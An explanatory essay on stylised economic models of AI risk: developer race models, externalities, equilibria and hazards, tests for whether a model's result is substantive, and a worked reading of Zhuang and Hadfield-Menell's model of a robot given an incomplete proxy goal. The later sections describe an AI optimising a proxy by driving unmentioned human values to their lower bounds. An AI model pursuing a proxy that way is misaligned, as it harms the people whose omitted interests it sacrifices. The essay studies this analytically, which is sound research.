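# Stylised economic models of AI risk and how to judge their results

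## Economic models of AI risk and the textbook ideas they use

Economic models of AI risk are small mathematical descriptions of how advanced AI might cause great harm, up to human extinction, and of how the people and firms around it would behave. In a typical model, an economist or AI safety researcher specifies a few parties, what each can choose, what each wants, and a chance of catastrophe, then works out what the parties will do and how dangerous the result is.

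A stylised model deliberately keeps a few features of a situation and drops the rest. A race model, for instance, may leave out the inner workings of AI systems, the courts and the temperaments of chief executives. Economists accept this because a real industry has too many parts to reason about at once. When a model has only five parts, a reader can follow each one from assumption to conclusion, change it, and see what else changes. The drawback is that a dropped feature may have mattered.

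### The vocabulary, on a lake with two boats

The example of a fishing lake is enough to introduce most of the terms. Two boats share the lake, and each owner decides how many days a month to fish. Fish become scarcer the more the boats fish, so suppose a day's fishing brings in 12 crates, minus one for each day of fishing by either boat that month. This is a complete stylised model, which leaves out weather and includes only one kind of fish.

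Suppose each boat goes out three days. With six days of fishing in all, a day yields six crates and each owner lands 18. If the first owner adds a fourth day, a day yields five crates, so the first owner's catch rises to 20 and the second owner's falls to 15. The first owner gains two crates and has no reason to care about the three that the second loses. That loss is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to AI companies. Many of the possible harms fall on third parties, so a company has too little reason to spend money on preventing them. The report's example is the victim of fake intimate images, who bears a cost that the developer of the image tool does not. In the models of competing developers, the external cost is usually a share in a common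 disaster.

The second owner will not stay at three days. If both keep adjusting, they settle at four days each, where a day yields four crates and each owner lands 16. Neither can then do better alone, because an owner who switches to three days or to five lands 15. A set of choices is an equilibrium when nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. An equilibrium is not necessarily a good outcome. Both owners here would rather be back at 18 crates each, but neither can get there alone.

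A situation can also have several equilibria. In driving, for example, everyone keeping left is one and everyone keeping right is another. Something similar may hold for AI developers. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, recall that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he answered, "I think so." If each firm would stop when the others did, but not otherwise, then stopping together and racing together could both be equilibria.

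To judge how bad an equilibrium is, economists compare it with what a planner would choose. The planner is an imagined decision-maker who counts everyone's gains and losses. One person who owned both boats would send each out for three days and land 36 crates, against the 32 that the separate owners manage. Papers differ on who "everyone" includes. A planner who also counted the people who come to swim in a quiet lake would keep the boats in harbour more often. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares racing AI labs with a common rule that is best for the labs taken together. Gan warns that this benchmark is not a social optimum, because it leaves out customers and losses to people outside the labs.

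If a third boat arrives, the same arithmetic gives three days for each boat and nine days in all, up from eight. A statement like this about how a model's outcome changes when one of its inputs changes is called a comparative static. Most policy advice drawn from AI models has this form. Examples are claims about whether risk goes up if one more developer enters, or what happens if a government rations computing power.

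Now suppose that the village gives a cup to the boat that lands the heaviest fish. Every hour that one owner puts in raises that owner's chance of winning and lowers the other's, without making the cup any bigger. This is a contest, a competition in which effort raises the chance of winning a prize that others then lose. In the simplest version, which economists trace to Gordon Tullock, a competitor's chance equals that competitor's effort divided by everybody's effort, so an owner who fishes for three hours against the other's one has a 75 percent chance. The contest is easy to confuse with the externality on the lake, because both make the owners fish harder than they would jointly like. The difference is that overfishing reduces the total catch, while the contest only determines who gets the cup. Gan includes both in one model, in which the labs compete for a commercial prize that favours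 whoever arrives first, and each bears only part of the danger that its own speed adds.

A principal is somebody who wants a thing done, and an agent is somebody who does it for them. For example, a boat owner who hires a skipper and pays by the crate is a principal, and the skipper is the agent. The owner also wants the engine to last, but engine wear is harder to measure than the number of crates, so the contract covers only crates and the skipper runs the engine hard. The number of crates is a proxy, a measurable goal that the agent is given in place of what the principal wants.

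That engine also serves for the last term. Suppose that in any month in which it is still running, it has about a one in a hundred chance of breaking down for good. This is its hazard, the rate at which a catastrophe arrives, given that it has not yet happened. Hazards add up over time, but probabilities do not quite. In Gan's worked example, a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year makes a cumulative hazard of 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe is then about 11 percent. The formula is

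P = 1 − e^(−H),

where H is the cumulative hazard and P the probability that the catastrophe has happened by the end. P comes out a little below H because the later months can only do damage if the earlier ones have passed safely. At small values the difference hardly matters. At large ones it does: a cumulative hazard of 1.39 means a probability of 75 percent.

The models differ in what they assume produces the hazard. Gan uses two sources, one that accrues for every month a system of a certain capability is in use and one that accrues with every step up to a stronger system. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, the danger comes only from pushing the technology further, so firms that stop can keep earning from what they have built without adding risk. Two months later, in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), the same two economists instead assumed that a safety threshold rises at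 a steady speed and that there is danger whenever the most advanced system is above it. A pause in that model leaves the firms exposed until safety has caught up. These are premises rather than findings, and they are the first thing to check for a reader who wants to know what a pause achieves in a model.

### Three families of model

The largest family of models is about races between developers. The players are firms, or sometimes countries, and each chooses between speed and safety, though the form of the choice varies. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide their resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. In Gan's model, labs choose what share of their computing power to put into making systems more capable.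 In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms advance at the same speed and each decides only when to stop for good. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a paper for the policy institute RAND, treats the United States and China as the players. It begins with the prisoner's dilemma, the standard two-player game in which each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. These models are used to study whether competitors will take more risk than they would choose together, and what would change that. They commonly use the ideas of externality, contest, equilibrium and hazard.

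A second family of models has one person and one machine. The person cares about many things but gives the machine a goal that mentions only some of them. The machine pursues that goal as well as it can with limited resources, so more of one thing can mean less of another. This resembles the case of the owner and the skipper, but here the agent may be far more capable than the principal and may lack limits such as fatigue or a conscience. The question is what happens to the things the person left out as the machine gets better at its task.

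The third family of models treats a powerful AI as one participant among many in an economy. In the textbook theory of exchange, people start with some goods, trade at market prices, and stop when nobody wants to trade further. The theory assumes that nobody can take another person's goods by force. Models in this family drop that assumption for the AI to work out when it would gain more from trading with people than from robbing or killing them. Somebody strong enough to seize a village's whole harvest faces the same choice. Seizing it brings in more grain this autumn, but may bring in less over time than leaving the villagers alive to keep planting.

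These families differ in how much of the danger they explain. Race models generally start from the premise that a careless or hasty developer may cause a disaster, and are used to study how much of that risk people will take. The AI in these models has no goals of its own. In the other two families, the harm has to follow from what the AI is trying to achieve. Some well-known economic work fits none of the three, such as Charles Jones's 2024 study of how much existential risk a society should accept in return for faster growth.

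### Cowen's challenge and the literature since

It mattered in 2023 whether a model explained the danger or assumed it. That year Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, complained that the people most worried about AI had no model at all. He began with an April post on the blog Marginal Revolution (2023), which asked for a refereed paper with "a formal model or calibration of some sort" showing that the risk is high. (Calibration means choosing a model's numbers so that it reproduces chosen facts or scenario figures.) He argued that if the chance of catastrophe were 99 percent, or 80, or even 30, somebody ought to be able to set out the basic mechanics in a model. He added that the absence of such a paper did not make the claims wrong.

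Cowen made the point more sharply the next month on the podcast EconTalk, an appearance announced on the blog in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023). A forum post, *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk*, quotes excerpts. After some twenty years of serious discussion, Cowen said, "there isn't a single model done. Period. Flat out." Cowen contrasted this with COVID and climate change, where sceptics can look at a model and say why they dislike it, and wanted the same for AI: "Let us see their assumptions and let's talk about those."

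Richard Ngo, who then worked on governance at OpenAI, agreed that the field had been slow to put its arguments into formal papers, but doubted that a formal model "would shed much light here". Ngo wanted to make the danger a credible scientific hypothesis, and people who found it credible would want it investigated whether they put its probability at 10 percent or 90 percent. One commenter under the forum post went further and called any mathematics at this stage a pretence of knowledge. Another had built a small simulation and sent it to Cowen, and the two agreed that it was "cool, but not actual evidence". An alignment researcher, who works on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, later replied with a model from the third family.

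Taken literally, Cowen's claim was too strong. In 2016, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a model of AI developers who trade safety for speed, and The Anh Han and colleagues followed with another race model in 2019. Neither is quite the model of "how the world is supposed to end" that Cowen had asked for, because a race model starts from the premise that the world might end. There was also little formal literature, and much of the writing on AI competition from those years, such as Allan Dafoe's 2018 research agenda, has no mathematics in it.

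That changed within a few years. Models of international races and of subsidies for safety appeared between 2022 and 2024, and prominent economists such as Jones and Daron Acemoglu began to study the growth and regulation of dangerous technologies. In 2026 leading theorists turned to the race itself. Drew Fudenberg of MIT, who wrote two of that year's papers with Andrew Koh of Columbia, had worked on patent races with Richard Gilbert, Joseph Stiglitz and Jean Tirole as early as 1983. Economists have studied firms racing for a patent since the late 1970s, and the AI papers take much of their method from that work. Fudenberg and Koh say the main thing they add is a danger that research creates and all the firms share. A reader who knows the older work can therefore ask whether a conclusion depends on that shared danger or would hold equally for two drug companies racing for one patent.

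### Where the conclusions go

People outside economics now use these models in current disputes. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. The heads of several rival companies voiced support, and an open letter asking the US government to back the necessary tools gathered more than 1,300 signatures. Critics replied that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, dated 24 September, opens with this dispute and examines when profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. On 29 September the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and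 audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. By November Gan had used a race model to judge whether the accord would slow anyone down.

Market structure is the other big subject. The UChicago News article *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* presented the work of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues to a general audience as guidance on how many firms there should be, whether governments should restrict computing power, and whether a state should build its own AGI. Bueno de Mesquita also used the model to explain why AI companies ask for regulation. That is a lot of advice to draw from one model, and each piece may rest on a different part of it.

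The caveats that should accompany such advice are easily dropped. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026), an analysis of the routes by which AI might destroy civilisation, cites race models but notes that their relevance to real AI development depends on their assumptions. It lists liability and the benefits of reliable systems among the factors that could change the outcome, and many stylised models omit both. Anyone who quotes a race model for or against a pause needs to know whether its conclusion would hold in any textbook model of competition, depends on a single debatable assumption, or could not have been known without solving the equations.

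## What makes a conclusion substantive when every theorem follows from its assumptions

Every theorem, including every useful one, follows from its assumptions, so this is not a good reason to dismiss an economic model, though it is a common one. People do not see all the consequences of what they already believe, and mathematics is one way to find some of them. In a Sudoku, for example, the printed digits determine all the others, but whoever solves it still learns which digit goes in each empty cell.

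Gibbard and Varian (1978), in *Economic Models*, describe a model as "a story with a specified structure". The structure is a set of assumptions in mathematical form. The story gives the meaning of the symbols, which might stand for firms and prices or, in the AI models, labs and catastrophes. In their view, a modeller asks what would follow if certain things were true, and deduces the answer. We learn things from the resulting theorems that "may not be apparent from an examination of the postulates alone", though sometimes they are apparent.

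Every theorem follows from its assumptions, so a critic who makes this complaint about a model needs to be more specific. The critic might mean that the conclusion is a textbook result, which economists have long known and which holds in any model sharing the same standard economic premise, whatever the subject. Or the critic might mean that it is an assumed result, which comes from one particular assumption and disappears or reverses when an equally plausible assumption replaces it. A substantive result is one that could have come out otherwise on premises the reader already accepts, so that somebody had to solve the model to learn it. These labels apply to conclusions rather than papers, and one paper can contain all three kinds.

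### A lab that chooses how safe to be

A toy model, far too small to describe a real company, is enough to show the difference. Suppose that an AI lab chooses an amount of safety effort, s. The effort costs the lab s²/2, so each further unit costs more than the one before. It prevents harm worth 10s, but the lab itself would bear only a fraction b of that harm, and other people would bear the rest. A lab that looks after its own interests chooses s to make

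10bs − s²/2

as large as possible. One more unit of effort saves the lab 10b and costs it about s, so it stops where the two are equal, at s = 10b. A planner who counts all the harm stops at s = 10. If the lab bears a fifth of the harm, so that b = 0.2, it chooses 2 where the planner would choose 10.

The net benefit to everyone is the harm prevented minus the cost of preventing it. This is 100 − 50 = 50 at the planner's choice and 20 − 2 = 18 at the lab's, a gap of 32. A government could close the gap by paying the lab 8 for each unit of safety. The lab would then gain 2 + 8 = 10 from each unit and choose 10 units.

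The model now implies that labs invest too little in safety and that a subsidy equal to the harm they ignore corrects this. Both conclusions are textbook results, which an economist who had never heard of AI could have written in advance. Gibbard and Varian point out that two models can describe different situations and have the same structure, in which case a theorem about one carries over to the other. If the lab were a paint factory and s were the quality of its chimney filter, the algebra would not change.

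The size of the shortfall is less predictable. The gap between the lab's choice and the planner's is 50(1 − b)², so it depends on the square of the share of harm that the lab ignores. Suppose the lab starts out bearing none of the harm and does nothing about safety, which loses the whole 50. If a new liability law makes it bear half the harm, the gap falls to 12.5. The law therefore recovers three quarters of the loss, rather than the half one might expect. It recovers this much because it leads the lab to add the early units of safety, which cost less than later units but prevent as much harm.

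The claim that labs underinvest can therefore be substantive in its size even though its direction is a textbook result. How far to trust the size depends on the cost curve. If the cost were s³/3, the same law would recover about 88 percent of the loss, and if it were (2/3)s^1.5, the law would recover exactly half. Solving the model is informative for a reader with good evidence for one of these curves, but a reader with no view on the curve learns only that the answer depends on it.

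Now let there be N labs that share any harm equally, so that each bears 1/N of it. Suppose too that customers pay a lab v for each unit of safety, and that v may depend on how many labs there are. Each lab then chooses

s = 10/N + v(N).

With two labs and v = 1, each lab chooses a safety level of 5 + 1 = 6. Then three more labs enter. If v stays at 1, each lab chooses 2 + 1 = 3, and the modeller can conclude that competition has halved safety. If v rises to 5, each chooses 2 + 5 = 7, and the modeller can conclude that competition has increased safety.

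Either assumption about customers is believable. Buyers who cannot tell a safe system from an unsafe one cannot reward safety, however many labs there are. If they can tell the difference, they can switch when one of five labs is careless, and v may well rise. The result that more labs mean less safety is therefore assumed in this model. A modeller who leaves customers out is still making an assumption about them, because leaving them out sets v at zero.

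A reader who accepts both forces can still learn something from the equation. Suppose v rises by half a unit with each lab, so that v = N/2. Each lab then chooses a safety level of 6 when there are two labs, 4.5 when there are four or five, and 6 again when there are ten. Safety falls and then recovers because new entrants cut a lab's share of the harm quickly at first, from a half to a third, and slowly later, from a ninth to a tenth, while the effect of customers grows by the same amount each time. A regulator who extrapolated from the first few entrants would be wrong about the later ones. The result is modest and holds only while v keeps rising, but someone who accepted both premises could just as well have expected safety to fall steadily.

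### Surprise as a test

A simpler test is whether a result is surprising, though the answer depends on the reader. The underinvestment result will not surprise an economist, but it may surprise an engineer who had assumed that a lab afraid of disaster would guard against it fully. Journals already apply a similar test. *Economic Models as Analogies* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues, 2013) notes that economic theorists typically cannot publish a result that others consider too obvious. It regards a solved model as a kind of observation, made by pure logic, which is new only to the extent that one had not thought of it before.

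Two readers can draw opposite lessons from the same theorem. *Economic Theories and Their Dueling Interpretations* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues, 2022) considers a theorem of the form "A implies C". A reader who thought C unlikely comes to believe it more if the conditions in A are weak. A reader who found C natural starts to doubt it if A turns out to be a long list of strong conditions. This doubt does not follow logically, since C might be true for other reasons, but readers reasonably suppose that an author would have dropped any condition the proof did not need. For example, a theorem that labs stop racing once the danger is high enough, provided that six conditions hold, could reassure a reader who expected labs to keep racing and alarm one who expected them to stop.

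A surprising result may also be an artefact, meaning that it comes only from how the modeller built the model and not from anything in the world. Rubinstein (2026) made one as a joke in *A ninny, an idiot and an economic theorist*, by turning a Chekhov story about an employer who bullies a governess out of her wages into a formal game. The employer has a list of excuses for docking her pay, worth a rouble each, and raises them one at a time. She can either give in or quit, and quitting costs her the equivalent of 8.5 roubles. Her leaving would hurt the employer too, so he never makes a demand he expects her to refuse. If both reason perfectly, she loses eight roubles when the list has 17 excuses and nothing when it has 18.

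The proof works backwards from the end of the list. With eight or fewer excuses left, she gives in every time, because losing at most eight roubles is better than losing 8.5 by refusing. With nine left she would refuse, since giving in once would lead to losing all nine, so the employer stops when he reaches nine. If the list starts with 17 excuses, he can take eight roubles before he stops. If it starts with 18, he would take nine, so she would refuse the first demand, and he does not make it. Her pay keeps rising and falling in a cycle as the list gets longer.

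Hardly anyone would guess this result, and its proof is correct, but it is worthless as a claim about wages. Rubinstein puts the word "insight" in quotation marks. In his version of the story, the governess refuses the first demand and leaves with a suitcase she has already packed. The cycle depends on both sides knowing exactly how many excuses there are and reasoning back from the last one without error, so it would break down if the employer could always think of one more excuse.

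Reasonable-looking premises don't guarantee a reasonable conclusion either. *Dilemmas of an Economic Theorist* (Rubinstein, 2006) gives the example of Adam in the Garden of Eden, who likes to eat up to two apples a day and is impatient. If he has no apple today, he will give up two of tomorrow's to get one, and if he has one today, he will give up one of tomorrow's to get a second. It follows that he would trade an apple a day for the rest of his life, starting on day 18, for a single apple now. He prefers one apple now to an apple a day for two days starting tomorrow, or for four days starting the day after, and the number of days doubles with each further day of delay. By day 18 it reaches 131,072, while a life of 120 years has fewer than 44,000 days. Rubinstein doubts that any set of assumptions can avoid absurd conclusions in circumstances far from those its author had in mind. This is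 a particular worry for models of AI, where an assumption that economists tested on ordinary business risks may have to be applied to human extinction.

A result can also be obvious and still matter a great deal. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described a market for used cars in which sellers know the quality of their cars and buyers do not. Each car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner, so every car ought to change hands. But at a price of 1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. If quality is spread evenly from zero upwards, those cars are worth an average of 500 to their owners and 750 to buyers, so buyers won't pay 1,000. The same happens at every other price, so nobody sells a car.

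Gilboa and colleagues call this proof "rather obvious post-hoc", but add that economists think it changed the way they see markets. Sugden (2000) reports in *Credible Worlds* that journals rejected the paper three times. Trade goes ahead as usual when neither side knows the quality of a car, so the outcome was open until somebody worked it out. That makes the result substantive by the definition above, even though it feels like something everybody knew once it has been explained. Readers can guard against hindsight by writing down the answer they expect before reading a paper's results.

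### Informative results and credible ones

How much we learn about a model from a result is separate from whether we should believe the result about the world. Even a sceptic like Rubinstein, who thinks a model can no more be right or wrong than a story can, accepts that models can be interesting or uninteresting, and realistic or unrealistic. The governess's cycling wage is informative but not at all credible. Economists would learn nothing new from the lab's underinvestment, though it is credible. A legislator deciding whether to leave AI safety to the market probably has more use for the underinvestment result, because it needs so few assumptions.

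A model on its own is not a claim about any actual firm. According to Gibbard and Varian, its statements become true or false only when somebody applies it to a particular situation, for instance by naming the labs. Sugden shows how wide the gap between a model and the world can be with a model by Thomas Schelling, in which dimes and pennies on a chequered board stand for two groups of people in a city. A coin stays where it is if, say, at least a third of its neighbours are of its own kind, and otherwise it moves to the nearest empty square that meets this condition. Sharply separated districts form even though the rule lets a coin stay where most of its neighbours are of the other kind. Sugden repeated the exercise on a computer and got the same result.

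Once all the conditions are included (two kinds of people, square plots, the rule about a third), the statement that such a city segregates is, in Sugden's words, "not an empirical claim at all: it is a theorem". Schelling wanted readers to believe the broader claim that mild preferences can produce sharp segregation in real cities. That claim cannot be deduced from the model, because a deduced conclusion is never stronger than its premises. It requires induction, as when someone who has seen segregation in Baltimore and Detroit expects to find it in Cleveland.

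One reason to trust such an inference is that the result survives changes to the model's details. Theorists try to find out which assumptions a result depends on. Schelling's result almost certainly does not depend on the square plots, since Sugden would expect much the same from triangles or hexagons. Gibbard and Varian ask for something similar from caricatures, which are models that deliberately exaggerate one feature. Their examples include Michael Spence's model in which education adds nothing to a worker's productivity, so that its value as a signal to employers stands out. A conclusion drawn from a caricature is more trustworthy when quite different caricatures of the same feature also lead to it. In the toy model, customers who ignore safety and customers who reward it are two caricatures of the same buyers, and the conclusion that "more labs mean less safety" does not survive the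 change from one to the other.

It is not enough for a conclusion to hold in other models, because they could all be wrong in the same way. Sugden therefore also asks whether the world of the model could be real, as one might ask of a realistic novel, whose characters are invented but must act in character. The assumptions should fit one another and what is known about how people and markets work. When the people in a model calculate brilliantly in one place and follow crude rules of thumb in another, for no evident reason, Sugden suspects that the modeller chose the assumptions to reach a predetermined conclusion. An AI lab that can compute the hazard twenty years ahead but never notices that its only rival has stopped would be inconsistent in this way.

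Economists disagree about how to compare models with the world. Gilboa and colleagues treat a model as one case among many, alongside experiments and historical episodes, and let the reader judge which cases most resemble the problem at hand. Aydinonat, in *Economic Models as Argumentative Devices*, objects that this overlooks the role of idealisations, the deliberate simplifications in a model, and proposes treating models as arguments. For AI the second approach seems safer. Nobody has yet seen a race to AGI run to its end, so readers have little evidence for judging whether a model resembles one overall, but they can still examine an argument premise by premise. Morgan, in *Experiments versus models*, gives a further reason for caution, which is that an experiment puts a piece of the real world in an artificial setting, while a model is entirely artificial and so supports weaker inferences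 about the world.

Researchers also disagree about the value of showing that something is merely possible. Gilboa and colleagues describe a practice in which theorists look for assumptions, however unrealistic, that reconcile some puzzling behaviour with standard theory. The same theorist may present the model as an explanation, then call it an exercise when facing a hostile audience. Sugden (2023), in *Good and bad justifications of analytical modelling*, calls this switch bad faith and sees little or no scientific value in such models when they are offered as explanations. A proposed explanation has to be one that could be true of the world, which requires more than logical consistency.

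Cowen has asked for a model of how AI might end the world. Anyone free to choose the assumptions can easily write one, and can just as easily write one in which all goes well. It is harder to reach either conclusion from premises that someone on the other side of the argument would accept.

### The order of the tests

A sensible first test, which needs no mathematics, is to restate the conclusion as one exact sentence with all the conditions that summaries tend to omit. For example, "more labs mean less safety" becomes "if the labs share the harm equally, and customers pay the same for safety however many labs there are, then each lab puts less effort into safety as the number of labs grows". The full version makes the doubtful condition easy to see.

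Next, the reader replaces the AI terms with words from another industry. If the proof still holds for paint factories, the conclusion is a textbook result, and anything new must lie in its size or in the exact conditions under which it holds. If the proof fails, or if the general premise does not settle the answer, the reader looks for the assumption that does by replacing one assumption at a time with a plausible alternative and solving the model again. When replacing an assumption reverses the conclusion, the useful argument is about the evidence for that assumption.

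If a surprising conclusion passes all these checks, the next step is to work a small case by hand and see whether the result comes from a real economic force or from something like the eighteenth excuse. The numbers come after that, since they are only as reliable as the curves used to calculate them. The last step is to ask whether the AI industry is enough like the model for the conclusion to count in an argument about what to do.

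## Restating theorems about an AI given an incomplete goal

A theorem written in symbols can look more informative than it is. The first test is to restate it in one plain sentence and see whether somebody who accepts its conditions already knows the conclusion. Models in which a person gives a machine an incomplete goal are good for practising this test, because their proofs are short and a conference reviewer has publicly applied it to the best-known one.

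That model comes from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2020. They begin with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and starved because his food did too. They ask when a machine that pursues an incomplete wish like this leaves people worse off than before.

### The model and its first theorem

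A human cares about L attributes of the world, so a state of the world is a list of L numbers. The human's utility U, which measures how good a state is, rises whenever any attribute rises. Resources are limited, so a state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a cost that also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a lower bound.

The human cannot write down all L attributes and gives the robot a proxy that depends on only some of them. The proxy rises with each attribute it includes. The robot then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as the constraint allows.

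Theorem 1 is that if this process settles at some state, every attribute omitted from the proxy is at its lower bound there. To see why, suppose one of them were still above its bound. The robot could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute included in the proxy. This would raise the proxy's value, so the process had not settled.

If the robot can always give up some of an attribute its goal omits to get more of one its goal includes, and it makes every such trade, it will end up giving up all it can. This conclusion adds very little to the conditions. The result depends mostly on Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's earlier assumption that cost rises with every attribute, so that everything people care about uses up something the robot could use elsewhere. They call the result "not surprising" and note that the final state may not be bad.

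### A website that recommends content

The paper's example is a website whose designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers put only ad revenue and engagement quality in the proxy, because well-being is very hard to measure.

The best state has all four attributes at 5, since 4 × 25 = 100, and its utility is 20. A system that maximises only the first two raises each to √50, about 7.07, and leaves the other two at zero, for a utility of about 14.1. Suppose the site starts with little revenue or engagement and plenty of diversity and well-being, as the authors imagine. If the system takes equally from the two neglected attributes, it passes through these states:

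| | Ad revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best state | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The early trades are good. Lowering diversity from 7 to 6 frees 13 units of the budget, enough to raise ad revenue from 1 to about 3.7. The last trades are terrible, because the system gives up all the remaining diversity and well-being to raise the proxy by 0.14.

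The loss is modest and depends on where the site began. A site that started at 1, 1, 5 and 5, with a utility of 12, would instead gain about 2.1.

The example does not meet all the conditions of Theorem 2, which is about unlimited losses, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that it does and that this is why optimisation loses utility here. The model requires a cost that rises with every attribute, and a sum of squares does so only while the attributes are positive. Pushing well-being from 0 down to −3 would use up nine units of the budget instead of freeing any, so the system stops at zero however low the bounds are. No feasible state has a utility below −20, so the losses are limited. The site loses utility only because it started above 14.1.

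### How the losses become unlimited

The result is different when the constraint rises everywhere. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth 2026), a philosophical study of the same model, uses two attributes, happiness x and beauty y, with the constraint 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. Utility is x + y, and neither attribute can fall below zero. The best state has both at about 3.32, for a utility of 6.64. A robot told to maximise happiness alone drives beauty to zero and raises happiness to about 4.25, so total utility is also about 4.25.

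If beauty can fall further, to a lower bound of −10, the robot takes it there, happiness rises to 4.32, and utility is about −5.7. With a bound of −100, happiness is still 4.32 to two decimal places, but utility is about −95.7. The robot has then given up 100 units of beauty for less than 0.08 of happiness. It keeps lowering beauty because each cut frees some resources, however few.

Theorem 2 generalises this. It requires that, for every level of utility, the affordable states that are at least that good form a compact set. A set of points is compact if it includes its edges and does not go on forever in any direction. Roughly, anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction must eventually reach a state that is either unaffordable or bad. The condition ignores the lower bounds. If the condition holds, the robot will end up below any given level of utility, however low, under any incomplete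 proxy, provided that a neglected attribute can fall far enough.

The proof is a longer version of the one for Theorem 1. The set of feasible states with a utility of at least, say, −50 is compact, so one of its states has the highest proxy score. From there, if the lower bound allows, the robot can reduce a neglected attribute a little further and use the freed resources to score higher still. The robot's final score is therefore higher than that of any state in the set, so its final state must be outside the set, with a utility below −50.

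The proviso about lower bounds is easy to leave out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state it in the theorem and explain it afterwards, but then conclude that the robot's states "will be unboundedly undesirable in the limit", whichever attributes the proxy mentions. That cannot be true of any single world in the model, because utility rises with every attribute and so cannot fall below its value when all the attributes are at their lower bounds. "Arbitrarily bad" describes a series of worlds, each with a lower minimum utility than the one before. Whether the minimum in our own world is low enough to worry about is a factual question, and many people would say that it is in the case of human survival.

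Theorem 2 also has a converse: if the compactness condition fails, at least one incomplete proxy does not cause unlimited damage. Neth gives an example in which x + y can be at most 5 and utility is x + 2y. A robot told to maximise y gives up one unit of x for each unit of y it adds. Since y is worth twice as much as x, utility keeps rising however far x falls. A robot told to maximise x in the same world does unlimited damage, because it gives up y to get more x.

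### What the reviewers made of it

In NeurIPS's public reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Reviewer 1 restated almost every result in a plain sentence. The reviewer restated Theorem 2 as the claim that moving very far must do unlimited harm unless it is possible to move very far without unlimited harm. The reviewer restated Proposition 2 as the claim that if some dimensions are fixed, one can compute utility while ignoring them, and thought this was more a definition than a theorem. The reviewer also wrote that the assumptions of strict increase "are doing a lot of work" and that a hasty reader could think more was happening than really was.

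The reviewer could not decide whether it was good or bad that such simple sentences were enough. The simple sentence seems a fair verdict on Theorem 1, but the one for Theorem 2 omits the compactness condition, which separates worlds in which every incomplete proxy can be ruinous from worlds in which at least one is safe. Neth's x + 2y is a counterexample to the belief that leaving anything out always ends in disaster. Before calling a theorem empty, it is worth checking whether the plain sentence has dropped an "every" or a "some".

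Reviewer 2 found it obvious that a robot with a partial goal could do a lot of damage, but others valued the formal statement. Reviewer 3 was glad to see a precise version of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's informal warning that a system will often set the variables missing from its goal to extreme values. Reviewer 4 rejected the whole set-up, partly because no AI system at the time could perform arbitrary tasks, but said the formal approach made the paper's contributions clear even to someone who disagreed with it.

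Reviewer 1 first scored the paper below the level for acceptance, then raised the score to 7 after the authors agreed to present a simpler model with linear utility. The 2021 version uses linear utility in the website example but keeps the general theorems, which are almost the same as in *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), the supplement to the submitted version. The supplement's explanation of Theorem 2 named only compactness as the key criterion. The 2021 version adds the low lower bound, which brings the explanation closer to the theorem.

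According to the NeurIPS meta-review, which weighed up the four reports, the case for the paper was that it could start a discussion "by formalizing accepted lore". In the Alignment Newsletter, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah similarly called the model a "nice formalization" of points the field had already made. A precise statement lets critics find the assumption they reject, as Cowen had wanted, but it does not give them new evidence that the danger is real.

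### Updating the goal

The paper's other results are about a human who can replace the proxy at regular intervals or switch the robot off. These options hardly help if the robot may behave in any way that raises the proxy, because it could sacrifice a vast amount of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue before the first check. In that case, the only safe instruction is to switch off at once.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, one that lowers an unmentioned attribute only when doing so raises a mentioned one. They define the sensitivity of an attribute as the utility gained from a small increase, divided by the resources the increase uses. In the website example, sensitivity is 1/(2s) for an attribute at level s. At the start, it is 0.5 for ad revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being.

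By Theorem 3, if the proxy mentions the most sensitive attributes, then any rise in the proxy close enough to the current state is also a rise in true utility. In the website example, pursuing a proxy for revenue and engagement raises true utility until all four attributes reach 5 and their sensitivities are equal. If the designer doesn't look again until the attributes stand at 7, 7, 1 and 1, the whole gain has gone. One contributor to the newsletter found it interesting that the frequency of updates matters even when the robot's moves are reversible.

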